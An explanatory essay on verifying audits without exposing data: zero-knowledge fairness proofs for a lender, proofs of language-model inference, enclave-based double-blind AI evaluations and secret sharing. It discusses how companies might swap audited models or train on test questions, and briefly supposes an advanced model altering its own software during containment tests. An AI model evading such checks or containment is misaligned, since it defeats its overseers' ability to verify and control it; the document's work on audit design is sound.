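Proof systems work with additions and multiplications, so the lender has to express "the gap is at most 5 points" in those terms. For each applicant *i*, let *g*ᵢ be 1 if the applicant is in the second group and 0 otherwise, and let *a*ᵢ be 1 if the lender approved the loan and 0 otherwise. The proof has to satisfy the following conditions.

- *a*ᵢ(1 − *a*ᵢ) = 0 and *g*ᵢ(1 − *g*ᵢ) = 0 for every applicant. Only 0 and 1 satisfy these equations, so the lender cannot enter one record that counts as 1,000 approvals.
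- The second group's size is *N*₂ = Σ*g*ᵢ and its approvals are *A*₂ = Σ*g*ᵢ*a*ᵢ. The first group's size *N*₁ and approvals *A*₁ are whatever remains of the totals.
- The rule *A*₁/*N*₁ − *A*₂/*N*₂ ≤ 5/100 becomes, after multiplying out the fractions, *D* = 5*N*₁*N*₂ − 100(*A*₁*N*₂ − *A*₂*N*₁) ≥ 0. A second condition with the groups swapped covers a gap in the other direction.

The lender's real figures give a *D* of 12.5 billion minus 17.5 billion, or −5 billion, so the lender fails. The 1,000 extra approvals raise *D* to zero, and the lender passes.

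The lender also has to show that *D* is not negative without revealing *D*. Proof systems keep only remainders after division by a large prime number *p*, much as the small example kept only the last two digits, so −5 billion becomes *p* − 5 billion, which looks like an enormous positive number. The lender therefore proves that *D* can be written with 35 binary digits, which limits it to between 0 and about 34 billion. A lender within the limit always has a *D* in this range, and *p* − 5 billion is far outside it if *p* is large enough.

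Solberg sets *p* to a prime of only about 2.1 billion because smaller numbers make the proof faster, but 12.5 billion and 17.5 billion are both too large to fit. He warns that an equation can hold for the remainders but be false for the actual numbers, which would let a cheat through. His system therefore proves limits on the size of the numbers at every step.

Finally, the proof has to recompute the hash tree, which takes about 200,000 hashes, and show that its root matches the one the lender published. Without this step, the lender could prove that an invented file satisfied the rule.

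The lender runs the proving software on its own computers and publishes the result. The auditor's software checks the proof against the root and the agreed formula, then accepts or rejects it. A lender with a 7-point gap cannot produce a proof that the software will accept. If it refuses to send one, the auditor will conclude that it could not pass.

### Why the auditor no longer needs an auditor

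This answers both questions behind "who audits the auditors?" The auditor cannot misuse the loan files, having only a root, a formula and a proof. Outsiders don't have to trust the auditor's verdict, because a journalist or a refused applicant can run the same check and get the same answer.

Mathematical proof also changes what corruption can achieve. In Strulovici's chain of guardians, any two neighbours can strike a deal to avoid a punishment. Here the lender could bribe the auditor to announce a pass, but the auditor would have no valid proof to publish with it. Liang and colleagues assume that the auditor may try to extract secrets but reports the outcome correctly. Once the proof is public, the assumption of correct reporting matters much less.

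Trask, Bluemke and colleagues predicted in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) that as tools for computing on hidden data improved, service providers would find it harder to justify demanding a copy of people's data. The same reasoning applies to auditors. An auditor who asks for 100,000 loan files to calculate one percentage gap would have to explain why a proof would not be enough.

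### ZkAudit and what its audits cost

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a two-stage system that applies this method to machine learning.

In the first stage, the company commits to its training data and publishes the commitments. A public source of random numbers determines the order in which the data are used, because a company that chose the order could use it to plant hidden behaviour. The company then trains the model, proves that it carried out each training step correctly, and commits to the finished model. In the second stage, someone sends the company a test to run on the data or the model. The company publishes the answer and a proof that it ran the test on the data and model it had committed to.

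Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried this on image classifiers and a small film recommender. They estimated the costs by multiplying computing time by cloud prices.

| Audit | What it tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship, to within 5 percentage points | Whether the system ranks a film lower than it should, using 600 samples | $0.42 |
| Censorship, to within 1 percentage point | The same, using 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
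| Copyright | Whether any of 1,020 training images resembles a protected one | $108 |
| Demographic disparity | Summary statistics by group | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How recommendations would change if the training were different | $8,456 |

In the two censorship audits, making the estimate five times as precise takes about 25 times as many samples and proportionally more computation. The counterfactual audit takes a lot of computation because the company has to train the model twice and prove both training runs. Checking is fast throughout, at roughly 6 to 10 milliseconds for each proof of a training step. The simplified arithmetic that the proofs require reduced the image classifiers' accuracy by less than one percentage point.

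The demographic audit is closest to the lender's case, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran it on photographs of flowers, so it shows the cost of the calculation but provides no evidence about discrimination. They point out that $8,456 is only 0.07% of the $13 million average cost of auditing a company in the S&P 500. This comparison is too generous because a financial audit covers a whole company and includes the auditors' wages, whereas the $8,456 pays for computing time on one small film recommender.

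ZkAudit hides the model's learned numbers but reveals its architecture (how its parts fit together). It also does not protect against tampering with the training data before the company commits to them.

Confidential-PROFITT applies the idea more directly to fairness. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), it lets a company prove that it trained a decision tree under fairness constraints without revealing the tree or the data. A lender with a simple scoring model could use this to prove how it built the model as well as how its decisions turned out.

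### When a full proof is worth the cost

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* measured how long such proofs take on an ordinary workstation. One test model, a small neural network trained on German credit data, took 6.7 microseconds to run once. Proving that the result came from the approved model took about 0.74 seconds, roughly 110,000 times as long, and checking the proof took about 0.15 seconds.

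The factor of 110,000 applies to a very short computation, so the lender could prove in about 20 hours that all 100,000 of its decisions came from an approved model of this size. That would be reasonable for an annual audit, but slow if the lender had to prove every decision while the customer waited.

A faster option is to prove only a random sample of decisions. Proving 1% of them cut the average proving time per decision to between 6 and 8 milliseconds for the two small models tested. Sampling is much more likely to catch widespread cheating than a single rigged decision. If the lender used an unapproved model for 1,000 of its 100,000 decisions, a random 1% sample would miss all of them only about once in 23,000 audits. If it rigged one decision for a friend, the sample would miss it 99 times out of 100.

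The paper concludes that full proofs suit audits on demand, where the auditor is not present when the company makes the proof and may want to recheck it months later. It recommends sampling for a constant stream of decisions, and enclaves where the people relying on the result are willing to trust the hardware. In published tests, enclaves used only about 1.05 to 2.13 times the computing resources of an unchecked run.

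Proof systems also lose some precision because they use whole numbers. Converting a model to whole numbers can change its results by up to 0.1%. If the lender approves applicants who score 600 or more, a score near the cutoff could shift by up to 0.6 points, enough to reverse a close decision. The paper therefore tells companies to confirm that the error is smaller than any difference that matters to the regulator.

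### How fast are proofs for large language models?

Large language models need far more computation than a credit model, but the proofs have improved quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested zkLLM, a system from 2024, and found that it took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The table compares zkLLM with three newer systems. The figures for Anthropic's FlashProve come from Solberg, who built Sable.

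| System | Size of the model timed | Proving speed | Hides the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | Yes, by design |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | Yes |

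Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes. The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so their speeds are only roughly comparable. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations of zkLLMPoT separately and added up the times rather than proving a complete run of the model. FlashProve normally proves only the most likely next token after a passage of 1,024 tokens, while a Sable proof covers a whole reply.

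zkLLMPoT is the closest of the four to a fairness audit. The company commits to its model before the auditor picks the test questions, so it cannot adjust the model to suit them. The auditor can then ask for a proof of how differently the model performs on two groups of questions.

An auditor can already afford to use Sable. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Proving 10,000 such requests would cost $640. Checking them would take a single processor core a little over two days, and the proofs would fill about 1.4 terabytes. But Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak an entire secret model, so he recommends Sable for models whose details are already public.

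Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that these systems prove facts about the wrong model. Companies run their models with fast but slightly inexact decimal arithmetic, whereas the proofs cover a whole-number version that sometimes gives different answers. In Solberg's tests, Sable's version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Solberg proposes that companies serve the whole-number version to their customers too. On two newer models, this lowered scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics by less than two percentage points.

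Song's alternative leaves the company's normal software in place and proves a random sample of its calculations, allowing for rounding errors. It gives a weaker guarantee. With the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the work on every reply and still pass.

### How Cloudflare audits a WhatsApp directory it cannot read

One audit of hidden records already runs at a very large scale. When Joe sends Alice a WhatsApp message, his phone gets her public key from WhatsApp and uses it to encrypt the message so that only her phone can decrypt it. If WhatsApp, or someone who had broken into its servers, gave Joe's phone their own key instead, they could read his messages and pass them on to Alice without Joe or Alice noticing.

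In 2023 WhatsApp announced a public log of its key directory to reduce the need for this trust, according to Real World Crypto's *Auditing Key Transparency* (2025). In September 2024 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare said it would audit the log (Meunier and Galicer, *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*). The log contains scrambled values in place of users' identities and keys. Each time WhatsApp updates the directory, it publishes the root of a hash tree and evidence that the new version only adds to the old one. Cloudflare checks the evidence and signs the result. According to Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor* documentation, anyone can monitor its work and verify the log on their own computer.

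The audit proves that WhatsApp has not deleted or rewritten earlier entries. The signed roots also make it harder for WhatsApp to show Joe and Alice different directories. If WhatsApp listed a false key for Alice, the entry would stay in the log, where her phone could find it.

The audit does not prove that a key belongs to Alice. A false key that WhatsApp added in the normal way would pass Cloudflare's check, and only Alice or her phone could recognise it as false. The audit also does not check the rest of the app, including whether it copies messages before encrypting them.

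Even so, Cloudflare can be useful without holding a list of WhatsApp users that could leak, and people who distrust it can repeat its work. The audit is practical because it checks a narrow property that hash trees can verify, with no need to prove a long calculation. The lender could do something similar by publishing a new root every month and having an outsider confirm that each one only adds records. It could then no longer change old refusals into approvals.

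### The objection that proofs are costly and answer only exact questions

Proofs of large AI systems are still slow, and the fastest ones leave out something an auditor would want. Speed is much less of a problem in the lender's case, where most of the work is recomputing about 200,000 hashes. Solberg's system needs about 2.8 microseconds to prove the basic step of a hash, which suggests a total of roughly half a second on one graphics card, although hiding the records would add to that.

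A more serious limitation is that the property to be proved must be stated exactly. Suppose the test plan counts only "completed" applications. If the lender marks 1,755 of its refusals in the second group as incomplete, the group's approval rate rises from 55% to just over 57%, and the gap falls just below 5 points. The lender could then produce a valid proof that it obeys the formula. An auditor reading the files might ask why so many applications were incomplete, but the software that checks the proof would accept it. Liang and colleagues warn that a proof is evidence about one property, not a general guarantee that a model is safe.

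Defenders have a good reply to part of this, because the auditor can keep asking questions after the lender has committed to its records. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues designed ZkAudit to allow these later tests. If the first result looks odd, the auditor could ask what share of each group's applications the lender marked as incomplete, and the lender could not alter its records to suit the question. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, cite ZkAudit as evidence that privacy and verification are compatible when the audit is an ordinary computation. But they also prove that some checks relying on outside judgement cannot be zero-knowledge.

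Many disputes are also about exact questions. A rule that limits a gap to 5 percentage points is already close to a formula, and a regulator does not need to read customers' bank statements to know whether forty lenders obey it. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) argues for using zero-knowledge proofs in this way, so that companies can make checkable claims about a model's performance and fairness without revealing the model.

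The reply does not cover the auditor who found the branch that was turning people away before they applied. She could have proved her suspicion while the records stayed hidden only if the lender had committed to its appointment diaries as well as its loan decisions, and someone had already thought to compare the two.

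## The case for running the audit inside sealed hardware

A zero-knowledge proof hides the lender's secrets from the auditor, but the lender still sees the auditor's test cases. Suppose the lender uses an AI model to score applications, and the auditor has invented 1,000 pairs of applicants, identical except for the group they belong to, to measure how often the model approves one member of a pair and refuses the other. To prove the answer, the lender has to run the calculation itself, so it sees all the invented applicants. It cannot alter a model it has already committed to, but it could train its next one to give both members of each of those pairs the same decision, so the auditor would have to write a new set.

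An enclave can protect both the lender and the auditor. The lender puts in its model, the auditor puts in her applicants' data, and only the count comes out. The enclave is part of an ordinary processor, which encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The processor creates the key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the owner of a rented computer could cheat customers by reading their data, or by running a different program from the one they asked for and sending back false results. Enclaves are supposed to prevent both.

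### The steps of an enclave audit

For the invented pairs, the audit would run like this.

1. The lender and the auditor agree on a program and read its code. The lender checks that the program outputs nothing except the count, since one extra line could copy the model into the results. The auditor checks that it does not save her applicants anywhere.
2. One of them rents a machine and starts the enclave. As the software loads, the processor measures it, which means computing a hash of each layer, from the firmware through the operating system to the agreed program.
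3. The processor signs these hashes with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. This signed report is the remote attestation. It also contains a public key that the enclave has just created.
4. The lender and the auditor each check the report. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer's certificate, and the hashes must match the software they agreed on. The report must also contain a random number that the person checking has just chosen, or someone could reuse an old report.
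5. If everything matches, each side encrypts its files, locks the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends both. Only that enclave can unlock them.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the count to whoever the two sides chose to receive it, and shuts down.

Suppose the lender secretly adds a line of code that emails the invented applicants to its engineers. This changes the program's hash, so the auditor's check fails and she never sends the applicants. Even a lender that rented the machine and hosted the audit could only switch it off. It could not read the applicants or change the count.

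### Checking the code behind the hash

A matching hash shows which program the enclave is running, but not whether the program is safe. To judge that, someone has to connect the hash to readable source code. Trask and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the public source code gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. The auditor can do this herself or ask someone she trusts. If the lender has substituted another program, one honest person can expose it by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch.

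The operating system should also have no keyboard, screen or remote login, because an administrator who could log in might alter the program after the processor had signed its hash. The chip's internal code runs below the operating system, and manufacturers keep it secret. Outsiders can't rebuild it, so users have to trust the manufacturer for that layer.

The lender and the auditor can both read a program that counts mismatched pairs. But an AI company may consider the code that runs its model a trade secret, and an evaluator may want to keep its scoring method secret too. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side hide parts of its code. A checking tool then confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that none of these operations can send data out of the enclave.

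### Attestable Audits and the problem of switched models

A company could pass an audit with one model and then serve its customers another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents an enclave system that runs the audit and also addresses this problem, and it sets six security goals for the system.

- **Model verifiability:** the result identifies the exact model and code by their hashes.
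- **Audit verifiability:** the result is tied to an approved version of the test.
- **Confidentiality:** the model and the test data stay secret.
- **Transparency:** the hashes of the software, model and test are public, and outsiders can verify how the software was built.
- **Statelessness:** nothing from one session remains for the next.
- **Output verifiability:** a customer can check that an answer came from the audited model.

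To show that customers are getting the audited model, the enclave publishes its signed audit result in a public log. The company then serves customers from an enclave too, which checks the model's hash against the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signature linking it to the question, the model and the model's audit result. An applicant who received an unfair answer could take the signed answer to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

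The company also doesn't have to read the test. The auditor and a regulator agree on the code and data, and the enclave runs the code in a sandbox, which keeps it from interfering with the rest of the system. The enclave releases only one combined result.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The enclave was short of memory, so they compressed the model by storing each parameter in 4 bits. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising text and responding to toxic or manipulative messages. The table compares the compressed model in the enclave with the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU) without one.

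| Measure | Compressed model in the enclave | Full model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The enclave did not noticeably harm the answers. Outside it, the same compressed model got 48.6% of the knowledge questions right in one run and 52.6% in another. Most of the loss seems to come from the compression, which is a problem for the audit because the enclave can compress the original model and certify where the compressed version came from, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike. For example, a regulator with a pass mark of 55% would fail the compressed model even though the original would pass.

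The prototype was also very slow. For 500 answers of 100 tokens each, the enclave would need about seven and a half hours and the GPU about four minutes. The cost given in the paper's summary is 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. At the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

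They also say that the design does not stop an attacker from blocking the connection, or a customer from working out parts of the model by asking it many questions. Its users have to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon. The company could repeat the audit on enclaves from several vendors and let people choose which signature to believe. But each enclave would hold the secrets, and breaking any one of them would be enough to leak them, so adding vendors makes the data less safe.

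### How the cost compares with a proof

An enclave does the same calculation as an unprotected computer, plus some encryption, so it adds far less work than the proof did for the small credit model. The difference is smaller for large language models.

| Method | Extra cost or time | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Hides the model from the auditor? | Hides the questions from the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
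| Sable proof, 32-billion-parameter model | 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation | About $1.56 | No | No |
| Enclave on an ordinary processor, 8-billion-parameter model (Schnabl and colleagues) | About 2.2 times the cost without an enclave | $5.80 | Yes | Yes |
| Enclave on an Nvidia H100 GPU | Under 5% slower, by Nvidia's figure | Not published | Yes | Yes |

A Sable proof costs less per token than the 2025 enclave prototype, even though Sable's model is four times as large. Ordinary processors are a slow and expensive way to run language models, with or without an enclave. The cost argument for enclaves therefore depends on the H100, the first GPU to support them. If Nvidia's estimate of the overhead is right, protecting a job that costs 12 cents would add less than a cent. But Nvidia sells the chip, and the organisations that tested H100 enclaves in 2024 and 2026 cited its estimate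 instead of publishing their own measurements.

For large models, enclaves have the further advantage of running the company's normal software, rounding errors included, which avoids Song's objection that proofs cover the wrong version of a model. But the auditor's guarantee then depends on a manufacturer's chip rather than on mathematics.

### A trial with public data in 2024

OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and Anthropic tried out the procedure in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old and freely available model, in place of its own models. The institute used five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of confidential data. The enclave ran on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud.

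Each side first gave the other mock files in the same format as its real ones. A researcher could then write and try out the test code without seeing the model or the questions. Both organisations reviewed the code, checked the enclave's attestation and gave their approval before the enclave received the real files.

With everyone on a call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives a looser figure for the running time of under two hours. By the participants' own timings, people spent far longer agreeing on the test than the machines spent running it, and they would presumably have taken longer with real secrets at stake.

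The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a test and run it together, but it protected no real secret, because the model and the questions were both public. It also exposed things that a real test might need to hide, since the researcher could see GPT-2's whole design and Anthropic could read the institute's test code. Participants found the security information too technical and asked for something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser.

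### The 2026 test of Gemini with secret questions

A test with real secrets followed two years later. On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested a private Google model using questions that Google could not see. If a company trains a model on test questions, even by accident, the model's score will be too high, a problem they compared to a student glimpsing the exam paper beforehand. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. Evaluators normally send their questions through the company's own service, where the company can read them, and rely on its promise not to keep them.

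The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, went through two tests. First, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with questions from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private questions to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's software, PySyft, handled the submission, approval and running of each side's code, according to its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

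The questions came from the reserve of AILuminate, MLCommons' benchmark for dangerous requests. No model had ever processed them. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Their writers worked under strict confidentiality terms, and MLCommons did not share the questions widely, even with its own working groups.

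Google streamed the model into an enclave that combined an Intel processor with a single H100. AVERI encrypted its questions before sending them and decrypted the model's answers. Its staff judged the answers themselves rather than leaving this to another language model inside the enclave, so they could notice a strange or evasive reply that an auditor who received only a final score would miss.

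The testers could not look inside the model to see why it had replied that way, so this was still black-box testing, though with much better secrecy. An enclave could in principle also run the deeper tests that Casper and colleagues wanted, such as examining a model's internal calculations, and release only the findings. Neither the 2024 trial nor the Gemini test included this.

*Double Blind Evals* does not give the number of questions, the running time or the model's scores. It describes AVERI's questions only as a selection from AILuminate, a family of benchmarks. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists 59,624 test prompts for AILuminate. The number of questions AVERI used matters because a short test can easily miss a rare failure. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 1 request in 100, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 questions without one, but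 only about a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000. Readers of *Double Blind Evals* can learn that the procedure worked, but not whether Gemini is safe.

### Google's part in checking its own enclave

The test ran on Google's cloud, although the questions were supposed to stay hidden from Google. Trask and colleagues explain that enclaves exist for people who do not trust the computer's owner. Google's staff cannot read the enclave's memory, because the chip encrypts it, and they cannot forge the chip's signature without the manufacturer's secrets. Google and the manufacturer would have to collude to defeat these protections, so an evaluator who thinks that unlikely can use Google's cloud without trusting Google.

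This is a good answer for enclaves in general, but it only partly applies to the Gemini test. Running the model with only open-source operations would have taken Google too much engineering work, so AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and the checking tool could not confirm that the hidden parts were harmless. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. The uninspected code handled the secret questions in readable form, and Trask and colleagues themselves warn that untrusted code in an enclave might copy data out.

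The evaluators depended on Google in two other ways. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and the hashes that users should expect, and outsiders have validated the process for building it. But nobody else can reproduce the individual builds, because they require private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, even though this check was supposed to protect the evaluators from Google.

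The announcement says that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a weaker claim, that Google could not see them unless it had hidden something in the uninspected code or tampered with the checks. Nothing suggests that it did either. Doing so would have taken planning and risked a scandal, whereas a company that receives questions through its normal service can keep them with no extra effort. The test protected the prompts better than a promise of confidentiality would have, but not as well as the design describes.

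The evidence also comes from the people who ran the test. *Double Blind Evals* has 30 authors, half of whom list Google as an affiliation, including Trask, who also lists OpenMined. Other authors work for AVERI and the Singapore institute, and they had good reason to protect their questions. A more convincing check would have an independent security team, with Google's help, try to extract planted questions from the enclave.

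### Larger models and companies that refuse

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s. Trask and colleagues say the next step is enclaves that span many chips. The participants in the 2024 trial warned that this could create new leaks, because the timing of messages between chips might reveal how a company's model works.

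*Double Blind Evals* also speculates that enclaves could help contain advanced models during cybersecurity tests. If a model changed its own software, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. This would require measuring the software continuously while the model was running, but in the procedure described, the processor measures software as it loads. *Double Blind Evals* warns that someone with access could change the code after the processor has signed the hash.

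It is unclear whether other AI developers will follow Google. Anthropic took part in 2024 but did not supply a model of its own. Among evaluators, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has shown interest. In March, five months before Google's announcement, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement to study evaluations in which data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. The agreement is meant to inform voluntary standards, and the announcement names no AI developer.

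Medical researchers have a similar need, since hospitals cannot freely share patient records and companies want to protect their models. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in August that MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI, could now run in enclaves on Google's cloud. The sensitive records belong to patients, so MedPerf is closer to the lender's case than the Gemini test is.

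The lender could still block the test of invented pairs, because OpenMined's system runs code only if both sides approve it. Beers and Toner note that in every deployment up to 2025, the company that owned the model could refuse any question. They suggest that the law should require companies to accept important research they would prefer to decline.

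## The case for dividing control among several parties

An enclave audit puts the lender's model and the auditor's invented applicants on one machine, so a single flaw in that machine could expose both. The lender can also refuse the test. Dividing control addresses the first weakness by splitting the secrets among several organisations, so none holds a readable copy. It can address the second only if the system can run without the lender's agreement.

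Trask and colleagues made the political case for this in 2020. As long as an audit requires a copy of the data, only parties that the data holder trusts or cannot turn away can carry it out. A tenants' association that suspects the lender of discrimination will never receive 100,000 loan files, and it may not want to be responsible for keeping them safe. If the audit needs only the answer to an agreed test, the association's size matters much less. Trask and colleagues thought this could bring "new types of checks and balances and fairer distributions of power".

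Trask and colleagues also argue that several parties could share control of the data, much as a safe-deposit box with two locks needs two people to open it. One example is smart electricity meters. The readings can reveal when people are at home and which television channel they are watching, but the meter company needs only statistics. Trask and colleagues suggest giving part of the control to consumer and privacy groups, which are unlikely to join the company in spying on its customers. They add that nobody involved would gain by falsifying the readings, so this arrangement, unlike an audit of the lender, could probably do without verification.

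### Splitting a number into pieces that reveal nothing

The basic tool is secret sharing. Suppose one of the lender's branches approved 37 applicants from the second group and wants to keep that number hidden. It draws two random numbers from 0 to 100, say 12 and 88, and calculates a third, 38, so that the total, 138, leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 101. The branch then sends one of the three numbers to each of three organisations, perhaps a regulator, a university and a consumer group.

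If the regulator and the university compare their pieces, they learn only that 12 and 88 add up to 100. The consumer group's piece could still be anything from 0 to 100, and each possibility gives a different answer, so 37 is no more likely than it was before. A faster computer wouldn't help them, because their two pieces contain no information about the answer.

The three organisations can also calculate with the pieces. Suppose a second branch approved 25 applicants and splits that number into 50, 60 and 16. Each organisation adds the two pieces it holds, and the sums are 62, 148 (which counts as 47) and 54. Together, 62, 47 and 54 make 163, which counts as 62, the correct total for the two branches. No one had to reconstruct either branch's figure, 37 or 25. This is the simplest case of secure multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly compute a result without seeing each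 other's inputs.

Multiplication takes more work, and a fairness audit may need it. Suppose the lender knows who received a loan, a public registry knows which group each applicant belongs to, and neither may show its records to the other. The number of approvals in the second group is Σ*g*ᵢ*a*ᵢ, where the registry holds every *g*ᵢ and the lender holds every *a*ᵢ. The three organisations must therefore multiply two hidden numbers for each applicant.

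If both of an applicant's numbers are 1, the registry might split its 1 into 40, 70 and 93, and the lender might split its 1 into 15, 30 and 57. Multiplying one set of pieces by the other gives nine products, six of which combine pieces held by different organisations. In one common method, each organisation therefore also gets a copy of the next one's pieces, and the three divide the multiplications among themselves.

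- The regulator computes 40 × 15 + 40 × 30 + 70 × 15 = 2,850, which counts as 22.
- The university computes 70 × 30 + 70 × 57 + 93 × 30 = 8,880, which counts as 93.
- The consumer group computes 93 × 57 + 93 × 15 + 40 × 57 = 8,976, which counts as 88.

The results add up to 203, which counts as 1, the right product. The organisations mask their results with fresh random numbers that cancel out. They do the same for the other 99,999 applicants, with a much larger number in place of 101. They then add everything up and reveal only the total, 27,500 approvals.

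Copying the pieces weakens the protection, because any two of the organisations now have all three pieces between them. The method therefore keeps the records safe from one dishonest organisation but not from two that cooperate. The method also relies on each organisation to calculate honestly. If the consumer group reports 89 instead of 88, the product comes out as 2, and nothing described so far would expose the error. Stronger versions detect false results, but they need more computing and more messages. An audit probably needs one of them, because an organisation that can change the total can change the verdict without reading a loan file.

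### How many keyholders should have to agree?

The pieces 12, 88 and 38 are useless unless all three are present. If the branch wants any two holders to be able to recover the number, it can pick a random slope, say 20, and draw a straight line with that slope and a height of 37 at zero. The three pieces are the line's heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 57, 77 and 97. Two holders can draw the line through their points and read its height at zero, which is 37. A holder with only one point learns nothing, because lines through that point can reach every possible height at zero. A curve that takes three points to determine would require three holders, and so on. The same method can split the key to an encrypted file.

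A low threshold makes the data easier to recover for honest and dishonest people alike. Suppose each of three trustees has a 5% chance of losing a key and, separately, a 5% chance of handing it to someone who wants to read the data. If all three keys are needed, losing any one locks everyone out, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. But a thief would have to corrupt all three trustees, which has a probability of 0.05³, or 0.0125%. If any two keys are enough, a lockout requires at least two lost keys and a leak requires at least two corrupt trustees. Each has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7%.

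| Keys needed | Chance that everyone is locked out | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |

Adding trustees can reduce both risks. For example, requiring four keys out of five is safer in both respects than requiring three out of three. This only works if the trustees fail independently. If they all run the same software and there is a 1% chance that an attacker controls it, the chance of a leak is at least 1% under every rule in the table.

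In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members study this kind of mathematics, held an election for three directors and four officers. It used Helios, an open-source voting system, and three trustees each held part of the key needed to read the result. According to the association's explanation, which Gutmann (2025) circulated in *When your security is too secure*, all three trustees had to take part so that no two of them could collude to learn how people voted or to decide the outcome. Then one trustee irretrievably lost his key, which locked everyone out of the result.

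The association ran the election again from 21 November to 20 December, according to NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose 'Key' To Their Own Election*. It replaced Moti Yung, the trustee who had resigned, and decided that two of the three keys would be enough in future. heise online's *WTF* describes this as a slight weakening of security. Under the 5% figures above, the change makes a leak 58 times as likely, though the original probability was very low. The change still looks sensible for a professional association, whose trustees have little to gain from reading the votes.

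The IACR's members could vote again, but an audit can be harder to repeat, because the lender might have deleted its files by then. A trustee might also refuse to take part, which has the same effect as losing a key, so the number of keys required determines who can block the audit. Suppose the lender, the regulator and the consumer group each hold one key. If all three are needed, the lender can stop any test by withholding its own. If two are enough, the regulator and the consumer group can run the test without the lender, but the lender also cannot stop them from reading its borrowers' files.

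### How Estonia linked tax and education records

Estonia tried divided control on real government data in 2015. Of the students who enrolled in information technology courses between 2006 and 2012, 43% had quit by the end of 2012, and universities suspected that employers were hiring them away. To find out, researchers needed to link the education ministry's records with those of the tax board. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how they did this without letting anyone see the combined data.

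The tax board usually protects taxpayers by releasing incomes only for groups of at least three people with similar characteristics. The researchers ran a second study this way for comparison. It lost 10% to 30% of the students, because anyone with an unusual combination of characteristics dropped out of the data, and its estimates of how many students worked were off by 4% to 13%. Applying the same rule to the tax records as well would have removed 84% to 97% of the sample.

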